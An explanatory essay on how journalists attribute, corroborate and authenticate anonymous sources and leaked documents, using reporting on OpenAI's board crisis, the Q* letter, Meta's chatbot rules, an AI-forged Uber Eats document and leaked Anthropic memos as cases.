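Readers see the agreed description as a short phrase, from which they can learn something about how close the source was to events. Willison takes his examples from a November 2023 *New York Times* article by Cade Metz, Tripp Mickle and Mike Isaac about the feud on OpenAI's board before it fired Sam Altman.

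The article's most direct sources are "three people who were on the call" in which OpenAI executives confronted the board after the firing. Willison infers that their accounts matched, which is reassuring, though all three may have been on the same side of the argument.

The reporters relied on an email "viewed by The New York Times" for Altman's complaint that a research paper by the director Helen Toner seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work and praise Anthropic's. The email is good evidence of what Altman wrote, but no evidence that his complaint was fair. "Viewed by" means that somebody showed the reporters the message, but readers can't tell who did or whether the reporters also saw the replies. "Obtained by" usually suggests that the newsroom has its own copy.

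"A person involved in the conversations" was the only source for the claim that senior leaders, including Ilya Sutskever, had discussed removing Toner. This source had direct knowledge, but readers have to rely on one person's memory and on the reporters' judgment of that person.

The article attributes its account of the board's divisions over new members to "the two people familiar with the board's deliberations". The word "the" shows that these are the same two people cited earlier in the article. "Familiar with" indicates the least that a source is likely to know, and a source described this way may have taken part in the deliberations. OpenAI's board had only six members at the time, so "a director" would have come close to identifying the source.

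"Briefed on", another common phrase in business reporting, normally means somebody told the source about the event, as a chief executive might tell an investor about a board meeting. A person briefed on a decision may have an accurate summary of it but usually can't describe who hesitated or what tone people took.

A named spokesperson's statement can seem to settle a question while covering only part of it. The *Times* cited three people familiar with an attempt by Anthropic's future founders to push Altman out of OpenAI. Anthropic's spokeswoman, Sally Aldous, replied that the founders had negotiated their exit on "mutually agreeable terms". Willison counts this as partial confirmation. Her statement confirms the departure but neither confirms nor denies the attempt to remove Altman.

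### AI stories against the rules

The same *Times* article handles direct quotation well. In the passages Willison reproduces, it paraphrases the anonymous sources and quotes a named spokeswoman. It is weaker on motive because it leaves out which side each source took in the boardroom fight. Corbett asks in his memo for a source's stake to be described, and here it is what readers would most like to know. The reporters may have had a good reason to omit it, since there were so few directors that saying a source had voted to fire Altman could have come close to naming the source.

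Reuters' single-source report on OpenAI's IPO plans is harder to reconcile with the agency's policy. Reuters reserves such stories for exceptional cases in which a trusted person has "direct knowledge", and puts them through a special authorisation procedure. Readers cannot tell from the attribution whether the source had such knowledge or whether an editor authorised the story. *The Wall Street Journal*'s earlier story perhaps made the decision to publish easier. In an earlier item, Reuters warned that it could not verify the *Journal*'s account, which followed its rule about being explicit on what it does not know.

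Bloomberg said its source was anonymous because the information wasn't public. Many articles explain less than that, but the same reason would apply to almost every leak, and readers can't tell from it whether the person feared dismissal, a lawsuit or only an awkward conversation.

Axios' story on the departures from OpenAI would probably have failed AP's test, though Axios isn't bound by it. One unnamed source praised Greg Brockman and another criticised the people who had left, but neither remark is information in AP's sense. The article gives no reason for granting anonymity and doesn't indicate either source's stake, though a colleague of Brockman's and a disappointed investor would deserve different amounts of trust. Named material was also available, because Brockman had discussed his priorities with reporters at a roundtable in July and written a blog post about the changes.

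An editor could defend the quotations because they give readers some idea of how people around the company saw the upheaval. Under AP's rule, readers would lose that. But an anonymous opinion is very hard for a reader to use, since its value depends almost entirely on who holds it.

### What readers make of unnamed sources

Many readers do not know the conventions. GetReligion's *Despite risks in a time of audience skepticism* cites a 2018 survey of Americans by the American Press Institute, AP and the research organisation NORC, in which 42% did not understand how anonymous sourcing works and 68% wanted news organisations to offer more information about their sources. Readers who do not understand the practice probably miss the difference between "involved in" and "familiar with".

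SPJ surveyed 361 journalists and 367 news consumers while preparing its new code. Among the consumers, 68% said they had seen unethical journalism in the past year, mostly complaining of bias, inaccuracy, missing information and sensational headlines. They also asked for more openness about editorial decisions, particularly the use of anonymous sources, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Should Current Events Affect America’s Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?* (2026). Lynn Walsh, who led the research, suggested that SPJ could publish examples of good disclosures with the code. She acknowledges in Trusting News' *Listen to what the public says about journalism ethics* that the surveys were not nationally representative. People who answer a questionnaire about journalism ethics may care more about the subject than most readers do.

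These surveys show what people say they want, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that gives some readers a story with a named source and others the same story with an anonymous one. They do not show that a better description of a source would make anyone believe an article.

A company's refusal to comment can also affect trust, and AI stories often pair an anonymous claim with a note that the company declined to respond. In research on "no comment" lines by RJI (2026), a journalism institute at the University of Missouri, 20% of consumers said they would trust a story less if it contained one. Reporters can address this, without exposing anyone, by describing whom they contacted and how often they tried. In the same research, 73% of the public and 84% of journalism professionals wanted more openness about such efforts.

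## Checking what an anonymous insider says

An attribution shows readers roughly how close a source was to events, but the reporter has to find out much more before publishing, because the source may have misunderstood a conversation, heard only part of it, or made it up.

### From claim to publication

Suppose an engineer says that the chief executive of an AI company overruled its safety team. The reporter would first ask how the engineer knows. An engineer who was in the meeting has first-hand knowledge and can describe who said what. One who heard about it from a colleague has second-hand knowledge, which can lead the reporter to the colleague but isn't enough for a story. Many accounts mix the two. The engineer may have seen failed safety tests but only heard that the chief executive ignored them, so the reporter has to ask how the engineer knows each part.

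Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified under oath in October 2025 in a pretrial deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that the memos he wrote for OpenAI's board before it fired Altman in 2023 relied heavily on Mira Murati, and that he did not check her accounts with the people they concerned. He said checking hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

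The reporter then looks for someone who can support the claim without having learned it from the first source. A person who has heard the rumour may simply agree when asked, "Did the chief executive overrule the safety team?" An open question about what happened at the meeting is a better test, especially if the answer includes a detail that the first source gave and the reporter has not mentioned.

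Messages, minutes and notes from the time are valuable because memory fades quickly. Less than two years after Altman's firing, Sutskever could not say for certain which director had asked him to write the main memo. He thought it was probably Adam D'Angelo, and all he could recall of the request was being asked whether he had screenshots. A document shows what somebody wrote on a certain day, but not whether it was true, and the newsroom still has to check that the file is genuine.

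Before publication, the reporter puts the claim to the company and, separately, to each person the story names, because a press office may not know what an executive said in a private meeting, and its interests may differ from the executive's. Some replies correct a date or supply a reason the source didn't know. A specific denial, such as that the executive was on a plane at the time, is much more useful than a flat one because the reporter can check it. A company might issue a flat denial whether the story was true or false.

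People who refuse to answer also affect the story. Farrow told The Verge that the directors who fired Altman said little beyond a phrase about his lack of candour and then would not take calls. Even Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, couldn't find out what had happened. As a result, reporters that weekend probably heard far more from Altman's side.

Some magazines then give the article to a fact-checker who did not work on it. One writer who started as a checker told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the checker receives all the reporter's materials, including the full list of named and unnamed sources. The checker often finds that a vivid scene combines several partial accounts. Peter Canby, who ran the checking department at *The New Yorker*, told the *Review* that checking there became broader after a Janet Malcolm article about the Sigmund Freud Archives led to a Supreme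 Court case. He also objected to the idea that checkers deal only with facts and leave opinions alone. News agencies work too quickly for a separate check and usually rely on the reporter and an editor.

If the company still disputes the claim, the publication can print the denial next to it. This is fair to the company and useful to the reader, but it doesn't make a weak claim stronger. An editor who wouldn't publish the claim without the denial probably shouldn't publish it with one.

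### Two sources or one

Newsrooms often want two sources for a claim, but the rule works only if the sources are independent. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much independence matters. Nobody has measured these numbers for real sources.

Suppose the reporter initially thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that a source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent source then multiplies the odds by 4. One source raises them to 12 to 7, a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. A second independent source raises them to 48 to 7, or about 87%.

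If two sources heard a claim from the same colleague, the second source doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, because the colleague would have told them both the same thing even if it was wrong.

| What the reporter has | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| No source yet | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| One source | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| Two independent sources | 48 to 7 | 87% |
| Two sources who heard it from one colleague | 12 to 7 | 63% |
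| Five sources who heard it from one colleague | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| The same five, wrongly counted as independent | 3,072 to 7 | 99.8% |

The calculation is a little too strict, because a second listener shows that the first did not invent the colleague's remark, which helps if the reporter suspected that. Sources can also be partly dependent, for example if two people attended the same meeting but discussed it afterwards and settled on one version. If the second source multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the chance would rise from 63% to 72%.

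Sources in AI reporting often share an origin because many people hear about important events that only a few witnessed. When a chief executive tells the whole staff about a new model, hundreds of employees can accurately report what they heard, but none of them has independent knowledge of the model. Investors get their information from the same few executives. A document can also be the shared origin. The Verge's interviewer remarked that people in Silicon Valley had passed around Sutskever's memos for some time, and everyone who read them could truthfully claim to be familiar with the complaints against Altman.

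Reporters can ask each source where a claim came from, but a reporter who has promised anonymity to two people cannot ask one whether the claim came from the other. Reporters at rival newspapers are even less likely to discover that they spoke to the same person.

### Two long investigations

With more time, reporters can trace claims back to people who were present. According to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz spent 18 months on their investigation of Altman, which *The New Yorker* published in April 2026. They began with the week in which OpenAI's board fired him and then took him back. This was a sensible place to start, because many people took part and left messages and memos behind.

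Farrow said they deliberately understated the number of interviewees in print. Even a total well over 100 doesn't show how well they supported each claim, since perhaps only three or four people witnessed any one conversation. They also had internal documents. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article's description of memos by Sutskever, Dario Amodei and other staff as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

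After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the events that led to his firing, but OpenAI published only a press release of about 800 words. Farrow and Marantz confirmed that there was no written report and that the firm had given its findings orally. They asked Altman whether anyone had heard the findings besides the two directors who oversaw the inquiry. He said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie, though Farrow allows that Altman may have been misinformed.

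A single source may be enough to disprove a statement about everyone who joined the board, because the statement is false if even one later director did not get the briefing. Showing that Altman knew his answer was false would take much more evidence.

The article also claims that a director wanted to vote against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business but appeared in the record as abstaining. OpenAI disputes this. The minutes cannot easily settle the dispute, because the allegation is that they are wrong. Readers have to weigh the company's denial against the word of people whose names they may not know.

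Farrow also spent months investigating lurid rumours about Altman's private life. Prominent executives repeated them to him as something everybody knew, and some of Altman's competitors were spreading them. Farrow found no corroboration, but he was careful not to say he had disproved the rumours, which would be very hard to do. A reporter who relied on how many people believed them, without looking for evidence, could have been misled.

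Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* covers a longer period and more of the company. Hao interviewed about 260 people and used correspondence and other documents, according to Wikipedia's *Empire of AI*. Intelligibberish's *90 OpenAI Employees Told Her the Truth. Here's What They Said* (2026), a blog post and a weaker source, says that about 90 of the interviewees were current or former OpenAI employees and executives. If so, they were roughly a third of the total. A group that large probably includes people from different departments and from both sides of the company's disputes, while a reporter's five friendly sources might not.

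The blog post also repeats the book's account that Sutskever reportedly told his team in 2023, "We’re definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) People tend to remember a remark that startling, and several may have heard it, so a reporter has a fair chance of confirming the substance. The exact words are harder to confirm unless somebody wrote them down.

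Farrow praised earlier work by Hao and by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter whose biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, came out in 2025. All three investigations portray Altman as an executive whom many colleagues distrusted. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the same former directors and executives may have spoken to more than one of the writers.

### The Q* letter

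Reporters on a breaking story have hours instead of months to check what a source says. On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Reuters reported that several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a project called Q*, which could solve grade-school-level math problems. The sources called the letter a key development before the board fired Altman, but only one item in a longer list of the board's grievances.

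Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) is fairly open about what the agency did not know. Reuters had two sources for the researchers' letter to the board, but it had not seen a copy and could not verify what Q* could do. The researchers who supposedly wrote the letter did not reply. The two sources did not specify the safety concerns in it, so they may not have read it.

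The article also reports that Murati sent a message to staff after Reuters contacted OpenAI. One of the sources said the message acknowledged both Q* and a letter to the board. An OpenAI spokesperson said the message only alerted employees to certain media stories, without commenting on whether they were accurate. The full text would probably have shown which description was more accurate, but Reuters did not print it.

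A source contradicted this account almost immediately, telling The Verge that the board had never received such a letter, so the letter had played no part in the firing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. The Information reported on the breakthrough but not on the letter. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who also said that the board had received no letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had ever written one.

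Meanwhile the original claim spread. In *Fortune*, Hetzner (2023) wrote that the breakthrough may have contributed to Altman's removal. The article honestly credited Reuters and its two sources, but it added no evidence.

Using the illustrative numbers from earlier, two sources who say the board received a letter and two equally good ones who say it didn't would cancel out, leaving a reader who began at 30% still at 30%. If The Verge's source was a third independent person denying it, the chance would fall to about 10%. But the sources were probably not equally good on every point. People close to the directors were better placed to know what the directors received, while Reuters' sources may have known more about what the researchers wrote. Those who spoke for the board may also have wanted to avoid suggesting that it had panicked over a mathematics program.

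Both sides could be partly right. Researchers may have written a letter that never reached the directors, or sent one about other concerns. The wording of the Reuters story is little help, because copies differ. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) says staff "sent" the board a letter, while another copy of the story says they "wrote" the board a letter.

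Later evidence supports some of the story by showing that Q* was real. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to *The Atlantic* that OpenAI was working on it and had applied it to mathematics, though they doubted that it was a breakthrough worth existential dread. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak", a reply reproduced in BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?*. His wording suggests that the leak was not wholly invented, but he did not mention a letter.

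The evidence suggests that the board acted for other reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the firing. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and his stated reasons concerned lying and the way Altman treated his executives. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner, testifying that year, described a pattern of behaviour with no single cause. It is still unknown whether the letter existed. If it did, it might have influenced the timing or one director's mood, but the claim that it was a key development now looks weak.

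### What witnesses later said under oath

Musk's lawsuit gave the public an unusual chance to compare stories from unnamed insiders with sworn evidence. Lawyers showed Sutskever a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Hagey and asked him whether particular sentences were true. He had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had. At the trial in May 2026, the jury heard from Altman, Sutskever and several other participants, some of them on video.

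Two of the claims in the table come from the November 2023 *New York Times* article that Willison used to explain attributions. Others come from Hagey's reporting, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) and in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

| Earlier claim | Sworn evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders including Sutskever discussed removing Toner from the board (*New York Times*, one source) | Sutskever discussed it with Altman and at one point supported it | Confirmed |
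| Toner told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission (*New York Times*, three people on the call) | Sutskever recalled her saying this, and more bluntly | Confirmed |
| Sutskever was waiting for a board that might replace Altman (Hagey) | Sutskever agreed, though he said "planning" was the wrong word | Confirmed |
| Sutskever sent his evidence in self-destructing files (Hagey) | He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak | Confirmed in substance |
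| Sutskever expected employees to cheer the firing (Hagey) | He expected no strong feelings either way | Corrected |
| Murati had doubts about Altman's leadership (Hagey) | Murati described her concerns in detail | Confirmed |
| Altman misrepresented the safety approvals for a model (Hagey) | Murati gave a first-hand account; Sutskever knew only what she had told him | Supported by one direct witness |
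| OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger (news reports, November 2023) | Talks took place, but Sutskever did not know who had approached whom | Partly confirmed |

The reporting proved fairly accurate, including the *Times*' claim about Toner, which had only one source. That result does not justify relying on single sources in general. In the illustrative calculation, a claim with one source is true 63% of the time, so 37% of such claims would be false.

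The sentence that Sutskever corrected describes what he had expected. Several people may have seen him learn how angry the employees were, and any of them could have described his surprise, but none could see what he had expected beforehand. Reporters reconstruct private thoughts because doing so makes a story easier to read, but a reporter who hasn't spoken to the person needs to know whether the source heard those thoughts from that person or guessed them.

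The claim about safety approvals shows how much better first-hand evidence can be. Sutskever had told the board that Altman lied to Murati about a lawyer's opinion, but under questioning he admitted that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through OpenAI's internal safety board. Futurism reports Murati's own testimony that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass that board. This appears to be the same episode. Her account is good evidence of what Altman said, but she would have needed the lawyers to tell her that it was false.

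Sutskever confirmed more about the merger than reports at the time had established. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic during the weekend after the firing, and recalled that they were excited about a merger but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very quickly. He opposed the merger and thought Toner was the director who supported it most. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, so his testimony cannot confirm or refute the original reports on that point.

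Sworn testimony independently confirms an anonymous account only if it comes from a different person. In a 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in her first extensive remarks since his firing, according to Fortune (2024). She testified at the trial in 2026. If she had also spoken anonymously to a reporter in 2023, her three accounts would still come from one person. The same applies to Murati. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her complaint that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Hagey's book had already described her doubts, and readers can't tell whether Murati was one of its sources.

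Testimony does add hostile questions from the other side's lawyers and the threat of a perjury charge. Jurors, unlike newspaper readers, can also watch a witness answer. The Mendocino Voice (2026) noted that McCauley, another of the former directors, seemed nervous and at times halting in her recorded deposition, but a nervous witness may still be telling the truth.

Witnesses also have interests, but lawyers can ask about them in public. Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left, and that the company was probably paying his legal fees. Those facts would give him a reason to go easy on OpenAI, so his criticism of its chief executive is somewhat more believable. Murati now runs a competitor, so she may have an incentive to be harsher on OpenAI.

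Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations, attributed others to "misunderstandings", and denied trying to deceive the board. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with him and OpenAI, and that Musk said he would appeal. But the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had lied to his directors, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The witnesses who accuse Altman of lying can describe what he said more reliably than what he intended.

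## Authenticating and publishing internal documents

A reporter who receives an internal document has to find out whether it is genuine and whether it means what it seems to mean. The newsroom then has to decide how much of it to publish.

### From receipt to print

Suppose a reporter receives a file that appears to contain an AI company's rules for testing new models. The reporter first checks its provenance, meaning where it came from and who has handled it since. A source on the testing team would normally have had access to such rules. A source who got the file from a friend can't know whether the friend changed it, so the reporter tries to reach the friend. The reporter also keeps an untouched copy, because resaving a file can alter the information stored in it.

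Comparing a leaked file with documents the company has published or produced in court helps authenticate it, because employees tend to reuse templates and the same names for teams and products. A forger outside the company might use a model's public name where staff would use a codename. An unfamiliar layout is weak evidence of forgery, because employees also write many informal documents without templates.

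Names and dates are easy to check, and a forger can easily get them wrong. If a document dated March names a head of safety who didn't take the job until June, someone may have written it after that date. Signatures can also tie particular executives to a decision, as they did in OpenAI's exit documents.

Files also contain metadata, which is information recorded by software, such as the author's account name and the time of creation. Metadata that contradicts the source's story is a serious warning, but a match is weaker evidence because anyone can edit metadata. A photograph of a screen doesn't contain the original file's metadata. Metadata may also include the name of the person who downloaded the file, so the newsroom has to remove it before publishing.

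The most useful check is often to question a second person who received the same document. If the document sets rules for testing AI models, for example, the reporter might ask what happens when a model fails a test and compare the answer with the text. Showing this person the document would be quicker, but it might prompt them to agree and would reveal what the first source had passed on. If the second person also has a copy, the reporter can compare the two word for word. A match makes it unlikely that the first source altered the text, unless both copies came from the same person.

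Finally, the reporter asks the company about specific passages, usually without sending the file, which may contain hidden marks that identify whose copy it was. Confirmation from the company settles whether the document is genuine. Sometimes a company disputes what a document means without denying that it is real, which is almost as good. A refusal to comment proves nothing, because many press offices refuse to discuss any internal document.

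### Forgeries made with AI

In January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food delivery app of cheating its drivers. The app supposedly gave each driver a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who would accept bad ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, asked the user for proof. According to his article *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, he received a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page confidential paper full of charts and formulas.

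The paper fooled Newton at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. But the source made spelling mistakes that did not appear in the original post, could not suggest a colleague for Newton to talk to, and mentioned that other reporters already had the paper. The paper also supported every accusation in the post, including some that had nothing to do with its supposed subject.

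Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect SynthID, a watermark that Google embeds in images its AI produces. According to Gemini's analysis, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted the account. Detecting the watermark is strong evidence of a fake, but failing to detect it would have been only weak evidence that the badge was real, since a forger can use a tool that doesn't add one.

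A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also read the paper for Newton and found mistakes in it. The engineer said that companies describe experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not outline sinister plans in writing. But Reuters has reported on genuine Meta documents in which staff discussed making scam advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A reporter who dismissed every incriminating document as too good to be true would miss some real ones.

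Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes a journalist other than Newton who also exchanged messages with the hoaxer and knew of the fake document. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) reports that some news outlets gave the allegations credibility before reporters exposed the hoax.

Newton points out that he would once have found such a paper highly credible because it would have taken so long to forge. The odds calculation used earlier for independent sources shows how much this matters, again with invented numbers. A reporter begins with a 30% chance that the source is real, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose half of real insiders could supply a long technical paper and only one hoaxer in 100 would take the trouble to fake one. Receiving the paper multiplies the odds by 50, to 150 to 7, which raises the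 chance to about 96%. If AI makes forgery so easy that one hoaxer in four does it, the paper only doubles the odds, to 6 to 7, and the chance is about 46%.

Length and technical detail are much weaker evidence of authenticity than they used to be, so reporters have to rely more on identifiable people who saw the document at work. Checking only part of a collection isn't enough. Newton recalls that when Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in 2017, the genuine messages made the fake ones more believable.

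### Genuine documents that mislead

A genuine document may still give readers the wrong idea. A draft shows what somebody was considering, and the company may have later rejected it. An extract may include a rule but leave out the paragraph that limits it. One side of a thread might contain an engineer's warning about a model but not the manager's reply that the team had already fixed the fault.

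Reuters faced several of these problems in its stories about fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the stories. In November 2025, Horwitz reported an internal projection that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents "present a selective view". He called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said Meta had later found the true figure was lower.

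This is a reasonable objection to an early estimate. But Stone declined to provide the later figure, so Meta was asking readers to discount the leaked number without giving them a better one.

Documents are also poor evidence of what a chief executive knew or intended. According to one document from late 2024, an anti-scam team working on advertisements from China was "asked to pause" after "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Reuters reported that it could not find out what Zuckerberg had said. Stone said Zuckerberg had told teams to redouble their efforts everywhere and had not ordered the anti-scam team's closure. Staff had also prepared briefing notes for Zuckerberg on another part of the problem, but Reuters reported that neither it nor Stone could determine whether he received them.

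For at least one of the stories, Reuters got its documents from more than one source. Employees in finance, legal, public policy and safety had written them. One employee with a grievance would have found it hard to shape the whole collection, although the sources still chose what to include.

### How much to show readers

| What the newsroom publishes | What readers get | Risk to the source |
|---|---|---|
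| The whole file | The full context, and a chance to check the reporter's reading of it | Usually highest, because the company can compare every detail with its own copies |
| Quotations | The exact words, but only those the reporter selects | Depends on how many people received the passage |
| A paraphrase | The substance, as the reporter understood it | Lower, though a rarely known fact can still point to a small group |
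| Only a statement that the newsroom "viewed" a document | An assurance that supporting evidence exists | Usually lowest, though the company learns that somebody showed it to a reporter |

Newsrooms often combine different ways of reporting a document's contents. For example, a reporter may quote two sentences from a document the newsroom "viewed" and paraphrase the rest. Retyping the whole text is another compromise. It removes the original layout and metadata, but also evidence readers could have used to judge whether the document is real.

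Quoting a message that went to 2,000 people exposes its source much less than paraphrasing one that went to six. Publishing a whole file can also harm people who had nothing to do with the leak, such as a junior employee named in it. Newton could post the forged Uber paper in full because he had no genuine source to protect.

### One engineer's opinion and a company's rules

On 4 May 2023 the research newsletter SemiAnalysis published a memo in which a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors, because outside developers were improving freely available models so quickly. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) explained that an anonymous person had shared the text on a public Discord server and had allowed them to republish it. They wrote that they had verified it but did not describe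 how. They had also changed the formatting and removed links to Google's internal pages. Removing the links was sensible, but keeping them would have helped readers judge where the memo came from.

Later reporting provided better evidence that the memo was real. The next day Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, named Luke Sernau as the author and reported that the memo had circulated inside Google since early April. Neither Sernau nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded to *Fortune*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, eventually told The Verge that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

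A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought Google itself had admitted defeat. Patel and Ahmad warned that the memo was one employee's opinion and said they did not share it. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the description of the source vague, but thought the text looked real and that its analysis would stand on its own even if it wasn't. It is fair to judge an argument about technology this way, because readers can check it themselves. The memo set off a public discussion about open models, but there is no good evidence that it changed Google's strategy.

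Meta's chatbot rules mattered only if they were authentic. In August 2025 Horwitz reported on a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out for staff and contractors which chatbot outputs were acceptable, and it allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Sernau's memo had no company approval, but Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules, according to the document.

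Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, according to Global News' version of the story, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised. It refused to provide the new version, so outsiders could not check the changes.

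Reuters quoted the rules at length but also reported passages that helped Meta. One forbade chatbots to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and another said the standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers. Including these passages made the story fairer and left Meta less room to complain that Reuters had taken sentences out of context.

Politicians reacted quickly, and Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta that it had revised the rules only after the Reuters report made them public. By Meta's account, he had the order slightly wrong, because the company made the first changes after the reporter's questions but before publication. The request for comment thus led Meta to change its policy as well as confirm the document.

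There is a good argument for publishing such rules in full. Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept them confidential but found it frustrating, because such documents are some of the best descriptions of how AI systems should be expected to behave. A company could answer that listing everything its chatbot will refuse would help people get around the refusals. This may justify withholding some examples, but it hardly justifies withholding a rule about romantic conversations with children.

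### Messages from inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei often writes long messages to Anthropic's staff. Heath (2026) writes in *Dario's big leak* that they "almost never leak", and could find only two exceptions by March 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that *The Washington Post* examined Amodei's essays and staff memos at length in November, so more of the messages may have leaked since March.

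The first exception was a Slack message from summer 2025 that *Wired* obtained. In it, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as writing that he was "not thrilled about it". Readers who saw only the decision, and not his unease about it, would have understood him less well.

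The second caused much more trouble. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon announced it would designate the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Within hours, Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees. He estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He also wrote that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise".

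The Information published the full text of Amodei's post on 4 March (*Anthropic CEO Memo*, 2026). So many staff had received it that they would easily have spotted any serious alteration. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei acknowledged the post as his, apologised for its tone, and denied that Anthropic had leaked it or told anyone else to. He said it was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

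Amodei was partly right that the memo was out of date, because OpenAI had strengthened the wording of its contract two days before the leak. It's harder to believe that the memo did not reflect his considered views, since it contained a detailed technical argument about what a model can and cannot detect about how it is being used. Even so, the memo is not proof that OpenAI's safeguards would fail or that he was right about the administration's motives.

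The leak hurt Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) reports that the memo jeopardized negotiations with the Pentagon, and Fortune (2026) describes a backlash from people who had broadly supported the company. A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, then said there was no active negotiation. But the memo cannot have caused the original decision to designate Anthropic a risk, because the Pentagon had announced that decision before Amodei wrote the memo.

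Publishing the memo still had some public value. The Information noted that Amodei had stayed calm in public while a Pentagon official called him a liar, and the memo showed how differently he described the dispute to his own staff.

Axios reported that it had "obtained" a copy of Amodei's apology, which Anthropic itself published. Readers can't tell from the word "obtained" whether someone leaked the document to the newsroom or the company sent it.

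In June 2026, *The New York Times* quoted Anthropic employees' private group chats, as reproduced in longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). The US government had given the company less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. One employee asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Another wondered, "Are we being bullied based on bad vibes?"

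The *Times* described these chats as "viewed by The New York Times" and did not name the participants or publish complete threads. This was sensible because an engineer chatting with colleagues has not chosen to speak publicly, whereas a chief executive writing to thousands of people can expect scrutiny. A complete thread might also have exposed whoever showed it to the reporters. However, readers could not see the surrounding messages or tell whether a few remarks were typical of roughly 3,000 employees.

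The chats are good evidence that staff were confused but almost useless for establishing why the government acted, because employees were passing around news reports that contradicted each other. A reporter who treated a chat message as corroboration for a news story might have been relying on an employee who had read that same story.

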